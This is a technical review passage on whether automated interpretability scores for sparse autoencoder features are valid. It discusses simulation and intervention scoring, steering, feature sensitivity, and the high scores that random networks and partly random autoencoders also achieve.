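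Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that the ordinary simulation score is a reasonable proxy for it. Zhang and Wang overstate this result when they describe it as evidence that the simulation score tracks causal importance. Ablation scoring tests whether the simulated activations are accurate enough for the network to use. An explanation that predicted the neuron's activations perfectly could score 1 without showing what the neuron does, as with the neuron that is active on full stops.

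Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations more directly. They sampled 300 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and the researchers collected sentences in which the neuron was active. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the activations in the test. One neuron whose explanation was "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. These results are about neurons, not SAE features, but they were early evidence that a high simulation score does not guarantee an accurate explanation.

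The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This correlation is weaker evidence against the simulation score than it seems, because all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weak when one measure hardly varies. The error rates are stronger evidence because these were supposed to be the best explanations.

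Huang and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For example, if the network uses a neuron to represent the year, copying that neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests on groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

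The explanation scores failed to identify some neurons that the network used for these concepts. The swaps had a much larger effect when the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words. Individual neurons may also be too small a unit, since no single neuron changed the network's behaviour in any of the tests.

### Features best described by what they do

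Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring evaluates an explanation of an SAE feature by the feature's effect on a language model's output. The model generates a few words after a prompt, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then assigns a probability to the explanation given each text. The score is the explanation's average log-probability after the amplified text minus its average after the normal text. If amplifying the feature makes the model write about fruit, the explanation "fruits and vegetables" becomes more probable and the score is positive.

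In a separate procedure, the explainer sees which next tokens become more probable when the feature is amplified, and writes an explanation of what the feature promotes. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output every time, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each intervention so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

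In tests on features of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores were higher for real explanations than for explanations shuffled between features, and higher in later layers, which are closer to the output. At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Because the two scores used different explanations of the same feature, this means that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't mean that good explanations fail to predict effects.

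One feature at that layer makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6, because it is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common. To describe the passages, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts the next word, but it could describe the feature's effect in one word. Paulo and colleagues call such features output features. A feature with a simple and useful meaning can therefore have a low detection score.

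Output features may not be rare. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and judged 19 to be faulty. In seven of the 19, Delphi had described the input to a feature that they thought was really about the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a newer system that combines interpretations of each feature's inputs and effects. Two researchers who did not know the system's scores rated 40 of these combined interpretations for plausibility. One researcher's pass-or-fail judgments matched the system's for 38 features, and the other's matched for 37. The agreement is good, but a researcher can find an interpretation plausible even when it is wrong about the network.

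A simpler way to measure a feature's effect is to delete it and see how much worse the model predicts text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure is also flawed. In some models, a few enormous activation values cause up to 99.9 per cent of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from several features whose other components cancel out. Deleting one of these features prevents the components from fully cancelling, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

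In GPT-2, which features do the most damage when deleted depends largely on the random start of training. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In the two Gemma 2 models, most of the top features recurred. If interpretability scores disagree with deletion damage in a model where the top features don't recur, the damage measure may be at fault.

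### Steering

Researchers also want to use features, most often to steer a model by amplifying a feature while the model generates text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's detection test. To score steering, they had a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

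They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's $\tau_b$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The relation depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, $\tau_b$ was 0.54. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, but each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could be due to chance. $\tau_b$ was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the five architectures and −0.20 for the fifth, which could also be due to chance. Both scores are averaged over each SAE, so the correlations don't show whether a high-scoring feature steers better than a low-scoring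 one in the same SAE. The two measures may also not be fully independent, because the concepts for the steering test came from the automatic pipeline. A wrong description could therefore lower the steering score of a feature that steers well towards something else.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.142 to 0.289, and raised them by more on the other two models. The rank correlation ($\tau_b$) between the SAEs' interpretability scores and their percentage gains from this selection was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective steering features.

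The data don't quite support that conclusion, because a gain is different from a final score. If two SAEs both double their steering scores, the one that was better before is still better afterwards. A near-zero correlation with the gain means interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it could still predict how well the SAE steers after selection.

### Features that miss what they should catch

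A feature for harmful requests is useful for detecting them only if it activates on nearly all of them, and a standard score gives little information about that. The score is based on passages that activate the feature and random passages that don't, so a harmful request that the feature missed would be included only by chance.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this kind of miss happens. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating passages, but no explanation, and asked it to write ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active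 on at most a fifth. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

Human annotators checked whether the generated texts had failed to activate features because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. They compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. The failures are therefore mostly due to the features.

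Even so, only about 6 per cent of the high-scoring features missed half or more of the new texts. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues tested only fairly common features that stayed active when the passages were shortened. These criteria excluded nearly four-fifths of their original sample of 10,000 features.

Features can have gaps like these because SAE training rewards using few features at once. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use fewer features on algebra text by activating only the algebra feature. Wider SAEs have more of these specialised features and lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Interpretability scores, however, tend to be higher for wider SAEs. When Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the median detection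 score was 0.74 for the one with 131,000 features and 0.70 for the one with 16,000. Choosing between SAEs by such scores alone would therefore tend to favour the wider one, whose features could miss more of the text they seem to describe.

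## Why do random networks and partly random autoencoders score almost as well?

Researchers also cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Testing this requires a comparison with a network that has learned little or nothing. If SAE features from that network score just as well, a high score can't be evidence of learning.

### SAE features against neurons

SAE features do well in the most common comparison. In the study by Cunningham and colleagues, they scored higher than neurons and random directions. By layer 4, however, an older method that looks for directions whose activations are as independent of one another as possible scored about as well as the SAE features.

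SAE features might have had an unfair advantage, because an SAE, unlike a plain direction, sets small activations to zero. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tested this by giving random directions a similar threshold, and their top-and-random scores did not noticeably improve. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that SAE features outscored neurons even when they kept only the most active neurons. SAE features also did better in blind human grading by Bricken and colleagues, with a median score of 12 against 0 for neurons, on a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

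So SAE features are easier to explain than other directions in the same network. But all of these comparisons used trained networks, so they can't show that training makes the features easy to explain. A feature might be easy to explain just because it responds to a word in the input, such as "vegetables", and that word appears in the same passages whether or not the network is trained.

### Networks with random weights

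Bricken and colleagues were the first to train an SAE on a random network, which they made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers found no sensible explanation for them. They concluded that training gives a network's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

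Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on much larger networks. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary network.
- **Re-randomised, embeddings kept:** random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, except that the network keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at its input and output.
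- **Fully re-randomised:** the same, with random embeddings too.
- **Untrained:** the weights that the network had before its first training step.
- **Control:** the trained network, but with a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

They trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer they studied, with 32 active features per token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. The main measure was the AUROC on fuzzing, a test in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

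For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. The appendix lists individual scores for 16 randomly chosen features per version, two from each of eight layers. They average 0.85 for the trained network, 0.87 for each of the two re-randomised ones, 0.84 for the untrained one and 0.49 for the control. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03 or less, so the trained network has no visible advantage over the random ones.

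Heap and colleagues got similar results when they used detection scoring, trained the SAEs on ten times as much data, or varied the SAEs' widths. On Pythia-1B, even a tiny SAE with only four active features per token had similar interpretability scores, though it reconstructed activations much worse. Some faults do lower the scores, however. When the SAEs for Pythia-1B were trained on only a million tokens, their scores fell sharply in later layers.

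Random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones among the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues report that automated scores also separated trained from random networks in the earlier one-layer result. They suggest that scores rise with model size because larger models get larger SAEs, whose features are more specific. But this may not explain why the gap narrows in larger models, because changing the SAE's width eightfold on Pythia-160M did not change the order of the versions.

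In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), however, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the data may explain the difference. In language, a particular concept is usually rare and often tied to particular words, so sparse features tend to correspond to meanings. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be as rare. The measure may also contribute to the difference, because the chess study checked features against known facts about the board instead of scoring explanations.

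### Structure that was already in the text

A random network can produce explainable features because it doesn't destroy the structure of its input. Suppose that the input at each token is a sum of a few feature directions out of many. With $z$ for the mostly zero list of feature strengths, $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the directions, and $\varepsilon$ for a little noise, the input is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

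A layer that multiplies this by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$, but leaves the sparse strengths $z$ unchanged. If the word "black" added one direction to the input, it now adds a different one, still only where "black" occurs. An SAE can learn the new direction as easily as the old one, even though $W$ is random.

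Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested whether the structure survives them. They generated artificial data from 512 sparse features represented in 256 dimensions, passed it through a small random network with a ReLU step, and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. SAEs needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the structured inputs than to reconstruct the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that a random network makes its output fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors trained on real text also became easier to reconstruct with few active features after passing through a random network.

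Random weights may therefore preserve existing sparse structure, strengthen it, or create new sparse structure. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters most in the Pythia models.

The control fits this account. It has trained weights but no consistent vector for any word, and its features score at chance. Features from the fully re-randomised network score 0.87, although that network has no trained weights and only gives each word the same vector every time. Consistent vectors are evidently enough for a high average score. The control doesn't show that trained weights contribute nothing, because the weights were not trained on random inputs.

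### Single words and broader patterns

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features than random ones, and looked for a measure that would show it. They chose token entropy. For one feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, across its most activating passages. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

It is 0 if the feature is active on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In the table, each figure is an average over eight of the features printed for Pythia-6.9B:

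| Version | Fuzzing, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Untrained | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Features become much less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained network, but not of the random networks. The larger samples in the paper show the same pattern.

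In the later layers, where the trained network's features are broadest, their fuzzing scores are lower than those of the random networks' features. With eight features per cell, a difference of 0.1 could be chance. But a real difference would make sense, because "active on this word" is about the easiest explanation to write and to apply. A researcher who chose between networks, or between SAEs, by average score could end up favouring the simplest features.

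Entropy can't replace the score, since the control has the highest entropy and its features are meaningless. The two measures work better together, because only the trained network has features that are both spread over many tokens and well explained. In the random networks, features spread over many tokens tend to have low scores. One feature of the trained network, in layer 20, has an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900. Its explanation is "Initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames", and the passages include the names of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie.

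### Are the random networks' features understandable?

One reply to these results is that the scores are correct. In the random network, a feature that is active on the ampersand scores a perfect 1.000, and one that is active on "vegetables" scores 0.960. Their explanations fit and are easy to understand. On this view, the only mistake is to treat the scores as evidence of what the network learned.

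I find that mostly convincing for such features, but not all of them are so clear.

The explanation "core, literature, meals, and fog" scores 0.915. Another, which lists "almost", "encouraging" and sometimes "mystery", scores 0.906. If these explanations are right, each feature responds to several unrelated words and still scores well, which Zhang and Wang warned could happen. The trained network also has such features, including one for the word fragments "inst" and "intim".

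A few explanations don't seem to fit their features at all. One feature of the fully re-randomised network is explained as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946, yet the printed passages show it active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple". It may also respond to thanks in passages that the appendix leaves out. If it doesn't, the scorer must have found the right answers without a correct explanation.

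Two results suggest that marking shortcuts, like those Chen found in stored fuzzing tests, do not explain the overlap in scores between trained and random networks. The control went through the same software and scored near chance, so the position or number of the marks probably did not reveal the answers, though Heap and colleagues did not test for shortcuts. The detection results are stronger evidence, because detection uses no marks and the networks still scored similarly.

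Neither result rules out a cue that depends on the feature. If the scorer reads several passages at once and most of them contain "cou", it could accept those passages because they resemble one another. This would work for single-token features but not for the control, whose active tokens have nothing in common. Shuffling explanations between features, as Chen did, would show how much of the score depends on the explanations.

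Heap and colleagues first released their paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. For the ICLR 2026 conference, they changed the title to attribute the problem to the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments support. They do not claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

### Random parts inside the SAE

An SAE could also score well without learning much itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random.

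The first experiment used artificial data, where the true features are known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each captured about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least when features occur independently, as they did here.

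Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when each feature is active.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
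- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which text activates each feature. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The interpretability score was detection accuracy on 100 passages for each of 200 features per SAE. GPT-4o mini explained the features and scored the explanations. The paper's abstract reports 0.87 for unnamed baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The results section reports 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, both with the BatchTopK architecture. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. All the scores come from a single run.

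The other measures are averages over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing tests how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about, say, Paris without altering others. For BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

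| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The abstract's figure for probing (0.69) comes from the Frozen Decoder, and its figure for editing (0.73) comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are often small, so a high score on these measures does not prove that an SAE's features are meaningful.

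The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 with the start instead, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues do not report interpretability scores for the tighter limit.

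The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their activation patterns can be learned even if their directions are not. A high score for them shows that the test measures little about a feature's direction, which researchers use to steer a model. It doesn't show that random activation patterns are easy to explain. The Frozen Encoder baseline tests that more directly, and there the score distinguished the random SAE from the trained one.

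The Frozen Encoder still reads the activations of a trained network. A random combination of those activations can reflect something the network learned, so its better features may be meaningful. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks, while Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with frozen random encoders on trained networks. Testing an SAE with a frozen random encoder on a random network would show how high the scores can go when neither the encoder nor the network has learned which text should activate a feature.
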